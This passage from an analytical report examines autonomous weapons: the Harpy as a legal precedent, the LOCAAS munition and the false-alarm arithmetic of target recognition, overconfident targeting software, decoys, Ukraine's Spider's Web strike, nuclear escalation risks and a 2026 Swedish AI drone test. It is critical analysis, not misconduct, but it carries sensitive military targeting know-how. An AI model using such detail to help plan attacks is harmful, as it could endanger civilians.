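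Russia launches Geran-2 drones in large numbers, and the air defences that protect a Ukrainian city must often be placed in or near it. A Geran-2 that searched for radars there would do so among civilians. The ICRC reports that armed forces have so far used most autonomous weapons where civilians are absent or kept out, so this would depart considerably from existing practice.

### How far the Harpy is a precedent

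Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons have an obvious example in the Harpy. Several air forces have kept it in service for many years, and it attacks a class of objects that are military by nature. If a commander may lawfully launch one against an enemy radar on an empty hillside, then a weapon is not unlawful merely because no person approves each target.

That conclusion seems right, and the ICRC's proposals are compatible with it. They would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the others, including by type of target. The disagreement is about what else the Harpy's service can justify. It offers little support for a weapon that looks for lorries or command posts with a camera, because the Harpy finds radars by their signals. A lawful attack on a hillside also doesn't show that using the same weapon over a town would be lawful.

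Years in service are also a poor measure of experience, because a weapon can spend three decades in storage. The relevant measure is the number of unsupervised attacks, and a record without civilian harm is weak evidence if that number is small. If a force had carried out ten such attacks under similar conditions and harmed no civilians, the true rate of harmful attacks could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 300 attacks without harm, the upper limit would be about 1 per cent. No public count of the Harpy's unsupervised attacks exists, so this limit cannot be calculated for it.

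Other autonomous weapons, such as ships' defensive guns, have a better-documented record, but it reveals little about how safe the Harpy is. According to the ICRC, many of these weapons are fixed in place, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. A Harpy in autonomous mode roams over a wide area without that supervision.

Bode and Watts see a more worrying precedent, arguing that decades of loitering munitions have gradually lowered the standard of human control that states accept, without open debate. Only three of the 24 models in their catalogue are mainly for attacking radars, while the rest are mainly for attacking vehicles or people. *Slippery Slope* (2021), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, names the Mini Harpy among the weapons that risk becoming lethal autonomous weapons.

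The history of the Harpy family only partly fits this worry. The Harop could attack many more kinds of target than the Harpy, but IAI also increased human control by giving it an operator who could watch and abort the attack. The Mini Harpy would break that pattern if its autonomous mode covered targets that emit no signals as well as radars.

Governments that want to rely on the Harpy as a precedent could publish how often they have used it without supervision, in what kinds of places and with what results. Bode and Watts ask states to release more information about how operators are trained and how they control these weapons. Without such information, the Harpy's long service is mainly evidence that states were willing to buy it.

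## Searching for missile launchers and command posts: the LOCAAS munition

A Harpy finds a radar by the radar's own signal, but a missile launcher may not transmit anything. A weapon that hunts for launchers therefore has to distinguish them from other vehicles by their shape or heat. American aircrews tried to find launchers in Iraq in 1991 and largely failed. The US Air Force then developed a small munition, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), to find launchers without aircrews.

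### The hunt for Iraq's Scuds

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired 88 Scuds, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. These were Soviet-designed ballistic missiles that Iraq had modified to fly further. The American-led coalition had hoped to prevent the attacks by bombing the fixed launch sites in western Iraq in the opening hours of the war. But Iraq fired only from mobile launchers, most of which had probably left their bases months earlier.

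Coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 of these launchers, and special forces claimed at least nine more. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) found "no indisputable proof" that aircraft had destroyed any, though it allowed that the true number might be a handful. Iraq probably started the war with thirty-odd mobile launchers at most, less than half the number the coalition claimed to have destroyed, and at least 19 survived. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*, UN weapons inspectors also found no hard evidence that aircraft had destroyed any.

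Most of the objects the aircrews hit now appear to have been decoys, tanker lorries and other vehicles that looked like launchers on radar and heat sensors. On 30 January 1991, the American command showed reporters a video from an F-15E fighter and said that at least three of the vehicles in it were mobile launchers. The survey concluded that these vehicles were far more likely to be commercial fuel lorries, whose drivers were presumably civilians.

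The crews had trouble finding the launchers, partly because Iraq fired more than 80 per cent of the missiles at night. When the Air Force tested its strike aircraft against a real Scud launcher in late 1990, the launcher proved "virtually impossible to find" at night, even for crews who had its exact coordinates. During the war, crews of orbiting aircraft saw 42 launches but located the launcher well enough to drop weapons in only eight cases.

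The hunt still seems to have had some effect. Iraq fired an average of 4.7 missiles a day in the first week and 1.5 a day after that, and the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, credited the coalition with significantly slowing the missile crews. But launches increased again towards the end of the war, and a crew in hiding can come out and fire again.

### A munition that searches alone

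Satellites could detect a launch and calculate where it had come from, but the launcher could drive away within minutes. Marzolf, in *Time Critical Targeting*, works out how quickly the search area grows. A vehicle that travels at 20 miles an hour may be anywhere within 35 square miles after ten minutes, and within 140 square miles after twenty. After half an hour the area is about 314 square miles. (Marzolf gives 707, but that would require a speed of 30 miles an hour.)

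The Air Force's answer was LOCAAS, a miniature missile less than a metre long, with a small jet engine and a laser radar that measures distances to build a three-dimensional picture of the ground. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that LOCAAS would search an area of about 62 square miles, compare objects there with a library of approved targets, and destroy any that matched. If it found nothing, it would destroy itself. The Air Force planned to buy 12,000 of them at about $33,000 each.

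A commander would have chosen the area and the types of target, but not the specific vehicle to attack. LOCAAS would therefore have been an autonomous weapon under both the ICRC's and the Pentagon's definitions.

Work and Marzolf both trace LOCAAS to the hunt for Scud launchers in the 1991 Gulf War, but Warwick, writing in *Flight International* in the late 1990s, dated the first stage of the programme to 1990, before the war began. The Scud hunt may therefore have given a purpose to a project that already existed.

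The programme aimed to build a munition that could tell different types of target apart and distinguish targets from "non-combatants", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)*. In one early flight, an unpowered version picked out a Scud launcher from a group of tanks. It carried no warhead, but its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, said it would have scored a direct hit. A powered version flew in 2003. That October, Lockheed Martin (2003) reported that the munition had reached an area containing the intended target and several "confuser" vehicles, chosen the right one and photographed it with a camera fitted in place of the warhead. Savage, O'Neal and Brown (2006), in *Powered low cost autonomous attack system*, report three successful free flights in which the munition identified and tracked ground vehicles.

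These results show that the software could recognise a launcher, at least on a test range. They give much less evidence of how often it would mistake something else for one. A tank looks fairly different from a Scud launcher, and the tanker lorries that had deceived aircrews in Iraq would have been a harder test.

### Why LOCAAS never entered service

By 2003 the Air Force had doubts about the accuracy and reliability of autonomous targeting. Flight International's *LOCAAS seeks to add man-in-loop* reported that these doubts had led planners to add a datalink so that a person could take part in the critical decisions. Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* reported that the programme had become the Air Force's top priority in armaments, but that its future might depend on putting a person in the loop.

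The datalink worked in tests. In one flight reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the munition searched an area and sent target reports to an operator. Savage and colleagues describe how operators could also use a commercial satellite to redirect the munition after release.

LOCAAS never entered service because, according to Work, Pentagon leaders thought it was too likely to attack unintended targets, especially if it searched a larger area or flew for longer. A datalink could have solved this problem, but it would have raised the cost and given the enemy something new to attack.

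Work wrote many years later and supports the explanation with a directive that the Pentagon issued only in 2012. But press reports from the time describe much the same doubts, so the account is believable. Work also presents the decision as evidence that the American military gives up weapons it considers too risky. It is good evidence for this one case, but the decision rested on a judgement about risk, and other leaders could judge a similar munition differently.

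### How rare targets produce false alarms

Simple arithmetic explains the leaders' concern about large search areas. Suppose an area contains 5 launchers and 2,000 other vehicles, and the software detects 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly reports only 1 per cent of the other vehicles as launchers. On average, it will report 4.5 launchers and 20 other vehicles, so more than four out of five reports will be wrong.

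Developers can set the software to report an object only if it matches the stored profile more closely. Suppose it then detects 60 per cent of the launchers and wrongly reports 0.1 per cent of the other vehicles as launchers. It will report 3 launchers and 2 other vehicles. Most of its reports are now right, but it misses two launchers out of five.

The table adds two other places, again with 5 launchers in each. All the numbers are invented.

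| Place | Other vehicles | Setting | Launchers reported | Other vehicles reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 2,000 | Sensitive (90% and 1%) | 4.5 | 20 | 18% |
| Valley | 2,000 | Strict (60% and 0.1%) | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Empty desert | 50 | Sensitive (90% and 1%) | 4.5 | 0.5 | 90% |
| Edge of a city | 20,000 | Strict (60% and 0.1%) | 3 | 20 | 13% |

The same rule applies to any search for something rare. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), which concerns the surveillance of people, gives it as a formula:

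Share of reports that are right = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

Here *s* is the share of real targets that the software reports, *q* is the share of harmless objects that it wrongly reports, and π is the share of objects in the area that are targets. In the valley, π is only about 0.25 per cent, so almost everything the software examines is harmless, and even a small *q* produces many false alarms.

A manufacturer therefore cannot give a single figure for how often its weapon's reports will be right. The sensitive software is right nine times out of ten in the desert, while the much stricter version is right about one time in eight at the edge of the city. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) makes this point about munitions like LOCAAS. A search for a Scud launcher in the desert will produce far fewer false attacks than a search for a command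 van around a highway junction. Jacques adds that earlier analyses had found that the rate of false attacks matters most to whether such munitions succeed. Each munition can attack only once, so one that hits a lorry cannot then attack the launcher.

Better software can reduce both kinds of error, but someone still has to choose between missing launchers and reporting other vehicles. The sensible choice depends on what happens after a report. If an analyst checks each one, the 20 false alarms in the valley mainly cause delay. At two minutes per report, the checks would take about 50 minutes, and the launchers might be gone by then.

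If munitions attack everything that the software reports, the 20 false alarms lead to 20 attacks on vehicles that may have people in them. The strict setting still leads to two. A commander who fears that the next missile will carry a nuclear or chemical warhead might accept more. But anyone who knows these error rates can estimate roughly how many wrong vehicles will be attacked, and can hardly call any deaths unforeseeable.

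A flight test with a few confuser vehicles can prove little about how often the software mistakes harmless vehicles for targets. Software that made this mistake with 1 per cent of harmless vehicles would have about a 90 per cent chance of getting through a test with ten of them without an error. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, testers would need about 3,000 harmless vehicles and no errors. Those vehicles would also have to resemble the traffic where the force meant to use the weapon.

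There is some evidence that people and software do better together than either does alone. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in October 2021 on an American test in which 44 per cent of the reports made by software alone were right, compared with about 85 per cent of those made by people alone. When people used the software to decide where to look, more than 95 per cent were right, and the work took about one hour instead of more than five. This supports using sensitive software to search and people to check. But the analysts had an hour, and a person with only a few seconds to approve a strike might do considerably worse.

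### When the software is confidently wrong

Error rates from a test hold only if conditions in use resemble those in the test. In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* described an experimental American targeting program that performed well with data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. When the program received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, its accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent", according to Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official.

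The 90 per cent figure was the software's own confidence score, not a measured success rate or an estimate by its users. Recognition software typically calculates such a score from how well an image fits the patterns it has learned, and the score can be high even for a kind of image missing from its training. An operator who sees "launcher, 90 per cent" beside a vehicle may reasonably take this as the chance that it is a launcher, and be badly misled.

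Overconfidence also undermines the strict setting. Requiring a higher score before the software reports an object removes doubtful matches, but not errors that already have high scores. In the valley, the commander might expect 3 correct reports and 2 wrong ones but receive mostly wrong ones, and nothing on the screen would show the difference.

The figure of 25 per cent is no guide to current systems, because it comes from Simpson's rough spoken summary of one experiment with software that was not in service, and recognition software has improved a great deal since 2021. Simpson blamed the failure on the training data, and that problem is harder to remove. Armed forces often have many pictures of one kind, such as satellite images, but few of an enemy's missiles from other angles or in other conditions. Developers try to fill the gaps with artificial images, which help only if they resemble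 what the sensor will record in use.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) still lists brittleness, the tendency to fail outside familiar conditions, among the main risks of military AI. The organisation argues that developers, rather than operators, must deal with it, and wants the Pentagon to certify systems before awarding a contract, using a record of their training data, known failures and suitable uses. This makes sense for a munition like LOCAAS, because a soldier in the field cannot tell by looking at it which angles or seasons are missing from its training.

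Several American experiments in 2025 tested software that planned attacks and gave advice on targets. Military Times' *Air Force experiments with using AI to seek combat targets* (2025) describes a four-day exercise in which software recommended targets in a simulated battle. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that software had produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but that some of the plans were not viable. In another experiment, the U.S. Air Force found the software about as accurate as people, and in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. These experiments provide little evidence about whether software can recognise a launcher under a net in the rain.

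### Decoys and disguises

The fuel lorries in Iraq looked like launchers by accident, but Iraq also built decoys. UN observers on the ground could not tell the best ones from real launchers by eye at more than 25 yards.

Strict settings offer little protection against a good decoy, because its builders have made it match the profile. Suppose the valley also contains 20 decoys, each as likely to trigger a report as a real launcher. At the strict setting, the software will report 12 decoys as well as the 3 launchers and 2 other vehicles, and the share of correct reports will fall from 60 to 18 per cent.

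Attacking a decoy in an empty field only wastes a munition, but attacking one beside a farmhouse may also kill the family there for no military gain. The commander may have accepted that risk only because the target seemed to be a real launcher. Commanders should therefore estimate how many objects in the area are decoys when they judge proportionality, as well as when they plan the attack.

If crews disguise their launchers as lorries, a target profile loose enough to match the disguised launchers will also match more real lorries.

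More information can reduce both errors. Marzolf describes the Air Force's hopes for sensors that compare reflected light at hundreds of frequencies and might distinguish real vehicles from decoys. But an enemy can respond with better decoys, so a false-alarm rate measured before the war may be out of date after a few weeks of fighting.

### Why a command post is harder to recognise

A missile launcher is a military object wherever its crew parks it, but an ordinary house used as a command post is a target only because of what the officers inside do. From the air, it may look exactly like the house next door, which may contain only a family. The officers may also move out, and the owners may return the next day.

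Better cameras would not make command posts in ordinary houses easy to recognise. To train recognition software, developers need correctly labelled pictures, but a picture of a house in military use may show no sign of that use. The software would learn to detect things that often accompany command posts, such as aerials, parked vehicles and people coming and going. Clinics, town halls and relief offices have these too, so the software would tend to mistake places where civilians gather for command posts.

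It would also be hard to measure how often the software raises false alarms. On a test range, testers know which vehicle is the launcher. To measure the error rate for command posts, they would need to know what people were doing inside many buildings in a real town, and the answers would change whenever a unit moved. A manufacturer could stage a command post in an empty building and show that its software finds it, but that would be little evidence of how many clinics the software would mistake for command posts in an inhabited town.

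People also make such mistakes. In February 1991, American aircraft bombed a bunker in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad that planners had identified as a command post, killing hundreds of civilians sheltering inside. Work notes that, according to one analysis, mistaken identification caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and that people made most of the mistakes. Since people also did most of the identifying, their share of the mistakes does not show that software would have done better.

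Work expects AI to improve identification, but mainly in areas such as air defence and air combat. The case is fairly strong there, because software can combine an aircraft's course, speed and radio signals faster than an overloaded crew can. A house suspected of being a command post has no course or speed to measure, and the evidence about its use usually comes from intercepted messages, informants or long observation. Software can help analysts sort this material, but someone has to judge whether an informant is reliable and whether the officers are still there.

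Once a person has made that judgement and chosen the house, a drone could fly there and attack by itself. As with the Harpy, the risk is that the situation changes between the decision and the attack. If the drone circles for two hours first, the officers may have left and the family may have returned, and the drone's camera could not detect this because it would show the same roof. The person who chose the house would need a recent report on who is inside and a way to call the drone back.

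## When the machine completes a human's attack: Ukraine's strike on Russian bomber bases

Once a person has chosen a target, such as a house or a missile launcher, software can fly the drone the last stretch without deciding what to hit. Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's strike on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025, is the best-known attack that commentators have described this way. The evidence suggests that pilots did more, and artificial intelligence less, than many early reports claimed.

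### What the drones destroyed

Ukraine's security service, the SBU, prepared the operation for 18 months. It smuggled small drones into Russia, hid them in wooden cabins on lorries and hired drivers who did not know what they were carrying. These were first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. They cost $600 to $1,000 each, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. Ukraine says it used 117 of them. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

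Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) lists five target bases. The strike on one, Ukrainka, failed because the munitions exploded on the way. Forces News' *Op Spiderweb*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that a fire and explosion in one cabin killed the driver transporting it. He was presumably a civilian, and better targeting software would not have protected him.

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) announced in *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'* that it had hit 41 aircraft and destroyed most of them beyond repair. In a later statement, *June 1, 2025*, it said it had destroyed 41. But RBC-Ukraine's *WSJ uncovers new details of Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb* gives the SBU's own estimate as 41 hit and "more than 10" destroyed. The Russian government denied that Ukraine had destroyed any, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Faces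 Struggle to Replace Bombers Lost in Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (2025).

Outside counts are much closer to the SBU's lower figure. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes* (2025) reports a NATO official's estimate, and The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* collects the findings of analysts who work from public images.

| Who counted | Destroyed | Other aircraft |
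|---|---|---|
| SBU, later statement | 41 | None given |
| NATO official | 10 to 13 | About 40 damaged |
| Janes | 12 | 2 damaged, 8 possibly damaged |
| The Insider | 15 | Up to 23 hit in all, judging by drone footage |
| Russian government | None | Some damaged |

Janes matched the drones' videos to aircraft in satellite images, and its count is probably the most reliable. It found that the attack destroyed seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and an An-12 transport aircraft. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports the same number of destroyed bombers, based on satellite images. The SBU also listed the Tu-160, Russia's largest bomber, but the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* finds no sign in images or video that Ukraine destroyed one.

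The gap between 12 and 41 aircraft may reflect the limits of drone footage rather than false claims by the SBU. A drone's video ends when the drone explodes, so it shows the drone reaching the aircraft but not the damage it caused. Janes lists two Tu-22M3s as only "possibly damaged" although the footage shows drones landing on them.

Percentages vary even more, because sources measure the losses against different fleets. Ukraine claimed 34 per cent of Russia's cruise-missile carriers. OSW, a Polish research institute, puts the loss at nearly 10 per cent of the long-range bomber force's strike potential, while The Insider estimates about 20 per cent of the bombers that were ready for combat. Russian air raids on Ukraine still grew, from about 90 weapons a day in January 2025 to 140 in August. Many of those weapons were drones that are not launched from bombers, so the increase does not show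 that the bomber losses were unimportant.

### Who flew the drones

The claim that the drones used AI rests largely on two sentences from the SBU. It said that some drones "switched to a pre-planned route using AI after losing signal" and that the warhead went off automatically when the drone made contact with a specific target. OSW went further, describing an AI-based guidance system. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) mentioned reports that Ukraine had used old bombers in museums as training data so that the drones would strike the aircraft's weak spots.

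There is much better evidence that people piloted the drones. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) quotes its head as saying that its best drone operators had gathered at a control point on the day of the strike. Forces News reports that they had trained for months, learned their targets at the last minute and studied plans of the aircraft with the weak spots marked. They controlled the drones through Russia's mobile phone network. The released videos show a free hobbyist autopilot program that can hold a drone steady and fly it along a planned path.

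In *We have the technology!*, an article in a Swedish military journal, Winberg concludes from these videos that the drones flew a set route and waited at the end of it, where a pilot took over. He writes that continuing along that route after losing the signal is "not the same as having AI". He traces the story about museum aircraft to a social media account that gave no source. The SBU did use the term AI, but for following a route, not for recognising a bomber.

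CSIS thinks image recognition probably helped the pilots, partly because the drones struck the points that planners had marked, though pilots who had memorised those points would have struck them too. CSIS acknowledges that there is "no public confirmation" of autonomous strikes. CEPA's *The Spider's Web Still Needs Humans* also suggests that AI may have guided the final approach, but reports "no direct evidence" of it.

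A drone that had lost contact with its pilot could have finished the attack in several ways. Winberg thinks it could have flown to a spot where planners expected a bomber to be parked and exploded there. It could also have followed an aircraft the pilot had already marked on the screen, or searched the airfield for anything shaped like a bomber and picked one.

A person chooses the target in the first two cases, though a drone sent to a parking space would explode there even if the bomber had left. In the last case, software would choose it, so the drone would be an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's test. It might still count as semi-autonomous under the American definition, because the bombers on one airfield are arguably a "specific target group". The SBU mentioned a pre-planned route, which best fits the parking-space case, but it has not said how many drones lost their signal or whether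 any of those hit an aircraft.

An airfield is about the easiest place to let software finish an attack, because bombers are huge, stand still in the open and have few civilians near them. The choice of aircraft still mattered. According to OSW, the bombers destroyed at the Olenya base were fully operational and taking part in attacks on Ukraine, while those at Belaya were in varying condition. A bomber that will never fly again has the same outline as a working one, so software that recognised only shapes could have wasted drones on aircraft that were already out of service.

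### What the success estimates measure

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone attacks from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. These are the most quoted figures on AI and drone attacks in Ukraine, but the paper does not discuss Spider's Web.

The software should help most at the end of the flight, when it steers the drone to a target the pilot has marked. Jamming, hills that block the radio signal and video delays of two or three seconds then matter much less, so the software plausibly helps a great deal.

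The size of the improvement is far less certain. CSIS conducted dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and reports that several interviewees from different organisations agreed on the figures. It gives no count of flights or comparison of similar missions with and without the software. The interviewees know the war at first hand, but some sell the equipment, and those who agree on a figure may have heard it from one another.

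The figures are not quite consistent, either. CSIS says that attacks become three to four times more likely to succeed, but a rise from 15 to 75 per cent, the midpoints of its two ranges, is a fivefold increase. It also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed in 30 to 50 per cent of missions without the software, so their success rate would not quite double. CSIS adds that a force now needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, but the success rates imply roughly the same numbers, so this is hardly separate evidence.

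The success rate also depends on which flights are counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 50 get close enough for the pilot to mark a target, and 38 of those hit it. The success rate is 76 per cent for attacks in which the software took over, but 38 per cent for all launches. CSIS does not specify which rate its interviewees meant. If they counted all launches for ordinary drones but only marked targets for the new ones, the software would look better than it is.

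"Success" means the drone arrives within what operators call a "reasonable radius" of its target. It will probably hit the tank or trench, but not necessarily where it would do the most damage. Even a direct hit may add little, because most FPV strikes on armoured vehicles come after mines or missiles have already stopped them, according to War Room, the US Army War College's online journal.

None of this measures whether the pilot chose the right target. If a pilot marks a tractor and the drone hits it, the attack counts as a success. The table below assumes 100 attacks in which pilots mark the wrong object one time in ten. The two success rates are the midpoints of CSIS's ranges, and the other numbers are invented.

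| | Right objects hit | Wrong objects hit | Share of hits that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot flies to the end (15%) | 13.5 | 1.5 | 10% |
| Software flies the last stretch (75%) | 67.5 | 7.5 | 10% |

The software has made no targeting errors of its own here, but the drones hit five times as many wrong objects because they now carry out the pilots' mistakes more reliably. A force that launched as many drones as before would hit more real targets and more wrong ones. It could instead use the improvement to launch fewer drones, destroying as many real targets as before without hitting more wrong objects.

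The software may also affect the pilot's choice. CSIS reports that recognition software now works at about a kilometre on average in combat, up from 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in 36 seconds. A pilot who marks a vehicle from that far away sees it less clearly, and may miss a red cross on its side that a pilot steering until the last moment might notice.

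While the link holds, the pilot may be able to correct the drone's course. If the link fails, the software continues the attack, whereas a hand-flown drone would probably have missed. The software therefore removes some of the accidental protection that jamming gave to people whom a pilot had wrongly targeted.

CSIS found that people still made the decision to attack, and the Institute for the Study of War (2025) wrote that drones with machine learning needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. The estimates therefore describe a person and a machine working together, and can't be applied to attacks where the drone picks the target. An estimate for those attacks would also have to account for how often the software picks correctly, and false alarms could make that rate very low.

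### Why Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons

The Tu-95MS can carry nuclear cruise missiles, so Ukraine had attacked part of Russia's nuclear forces. According to *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, Moscow had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response. Russia's published policy of 2024, which Kristensen and colleagues quote, lists several conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons, including an attack on critically important state or military infrastructure that would disrupt the response of its nuclear forces.

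Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, argues that Russia showed restraint mainly because the bombers have in practice become conventional weapons. Russia has for years launched conventional missiles from them, first at Syria and then at Ukraine. The NATO official said the destroyed aircraft had launched more than 3,000 cruise missiles at Ukraine.

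The bombers also matter least to Russia's ability to retaliate. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, with 892 on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines and only about 200, or 11 per cent, at bomber bases. Fabian Hoffmann argues in *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* (Missile Matters) that Russia probably does not expect its bombers to survive a full-scale nuclear war. It relies on submarines and road-mobile missiles to strike back. He thinks destroying even one missile submarine in dock would have been much more dangerous.

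Starchak concludes that attacks of this kind in a local conventional war "will not provoke a nuclear response". One case cannot support such a general claim, especially a case involving seven of 60 or 70 heavy bombers. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Debates on Dynamite* argues that nuclear deterrence works mainly at the higher levels of escalation and hardly at all at the lower ones. This fits what happened in June 2025, but an attacker cannot work out from it where the higher levels begin.

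Another of Russia's conditions is a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross its border. The Spider's Web drones took off inside Russia, so the wording did not cover them. Starchak asks how a state should respond if nobody admits to such an attack. Ukraine claimed this one within hours, but a government that does not know who attacked its bombers might suspect a much more powerful enemy.

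### Launchers that a state fears losing

Mobile nuclear launchers protect a country only if enough of them would survive an attack. Suppose a country has 100 and believes it needs 20 to deter its enemies. If an enemy can destroy 50, the government can wait to find out what is happening and still retaliate. If the enemy can destroy 90, only ten would be left, so a government that believes such an attack has begun has a reason to fire first, even if it is not certain.

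This pressure depends on what the government fears, whether or not the drones can find the launchers. It also leaves little time to check warnings, and a false one is most dangerous when a government believes waiting is too risky. Kristensen and colleagues write that Russia keeps missiles in silos and on submarines ready to launch within minutes. According to War on the Rocks, Russia's strategic forces prepare to retaliate after an attack, to launch during one and possibly to launch on warning alone.

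The main argument against this worry is that hidden launchers are very hard to destroy all at once. The American-led coalition failed to do this in Iraq in 1991, even though it controlled the air, and small drones cannot reach submarines at sea. An attacker would also need nearly every strike to succeed at once. Ukraine could accept the failure of its strike on one of the five bases in Spider's Web, but a state that failed to completely disarm a nuclear power could lose its cities in retaliation.

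Having many launchers also helps the defender. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of destroying them all. But against a country with ten launchers the chance is about 35 per cent, so the argument is much weaker for small nuclear powers. The calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. This would not hold if the attacker obtained a list of hiding places, which might let it destroy nearly all of them.

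Concealment protects mobile launchers only when they are away from their bases. Starchak warns that later operations could target submarines in port and missile systems whose coordinates are known. Sending launchers into the forest during a crisis would protect them, but an enemy might take it as preparation for an attack.

Governments can also respond to a new threat without firing anything. Satellite images since the strike show that Russia has moved most of its Tu-95s to Ukrainka, the base the drones failed to reach, and scattered its Tu-160s. It has also reportedly put anti-drone nets at a submarine base, according to Kristensen and colleagues. Such measures take months, so they reduce the danger more before a crisis than during one. For a large power such as Russia, the survivability argument seems stronger for now, as long as its leaders believe it.

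### Command systems with two uses

Concealment and numbers protect launchers better than they protect the radars, aircraft and communications that a government uses to detect an attack and send orders. There are fewer of these systems, and some serve both conventional and nuclear forces. James Acton's article *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) examines how their vulnerability raises the risk of "an inadvertent nuclear war", meaning one that neither side intended.

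Suppose a state destroys an early-warning radar so that its conventional drones can get through. The radar also detects nuclear missiles. Its owner cannot tell whether the attacker wanted to protect the drones or hide a nuclear strike, and losing the radar makes it harder to find out. Damage to the communications that carry launch orders creates a similar fear, because the launchers may survive but never receive the order to fire.

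Spider's Web came close to this problem. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* cites Ukrainian assessments that the 41 aircraft included some used for nuclear command and control. Janes' list contains no aircraft built specifically for that purpose, but it includes two A-50 radar planes, which direct fighters and coordinate missile strikes, as possibly damaged. The SBU later celebrated the destruction of part of Russia's "nuclear triad" of land, sea and air forces. The strike may have been aimed at conventional missile carriers, as its defenders say, but Russian officials could have read the SBU's statement as describing an attack on their nuclear forces.

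Backup systems for sending launch orders reduce the pressure to fire early, as spare launchers do, because a country that trusts them can still fire after losing a command post. Kristensen and colleagues describe a Russian missile that carries no warhead and probably serves as a reserve transmitter for launch codes.

The danger grows if drones choose their own targets. A Harpy-type weapon identifies a radar by its signal, which does not show whether the radar also warns of nuclear attack. Russia's Iskander launchers can fire both conventional and nuclear missiles, and they look the same on camera in either case. Kristensen and colleagues have seen no sign that Russia normally keeps nuclear warheads on such launchers, so most attacks on them would probably destroy only conventional weapons. That could change overnight in a crisis. An intelligence officer might learn of the change and take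 those launchers off the target list, but a drone already searching for "any launcher of this model" would still attack them.

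## When the drone picks the target: a Swedish test and deaths in Zaporizhzhia

Pilots chose which bombers to attack in Operation Spider's Web, but software reportedly chose the target in two drone attacks in 2026. In January, a drone on a Swedish test range picked out an armoured vehicle and attacked it while a pilot stood by. In July, a Russian drone that apparently nobody could call back killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia.

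### The test at Karlskoga

The Swedish drone comes from ALMA, a project in which the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors is developing cheap attack drones. The software is from Scaleout Systems, which researchers at Uppsala University founded in 2018 to bring machine learning to civilian lorries. According to 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026), Scaleout turned to defence after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

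InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) reports that the drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had defined the mission and its limits, and someone pressed a button to start it. The radio link stayed up throughout, and a pilot was ready to take over but never did. Amir (2026) notes in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone also relied on a map that people had drawn.

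Because the software chose the vehicle, the drone acted as an autonomous weapon under both the ICRC's and the Pentagon's definitions, with a human on the loop. The headline of *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) describes such drones as needing "no human input and zero external comms". The makers may intend them to work that way, but in January a person could have intervened.

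The Harpy and LOCAAS could already pick out targets by themselves. The Swedish drone also compared the objects it had found and identified the most valuable one.

### Scaleout's account of a strike demonstration

In February, Scaleout published its own description of a strike demonstration, *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). It is probably about the same event, since it also describes a winter test at Karlskoga, and SOFF, the Swedish defence industry association, lists BAE Systems Bofors among Scaleout's customers and partners. But the description mentions neither BAE nor ALMA and gives the drone another name.

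The software in Scaleout's demonstration looked for mobile missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. An engineering vehicle is not one of these. It may have stood in for one of the three, or Scaleout may be describing a different flight.

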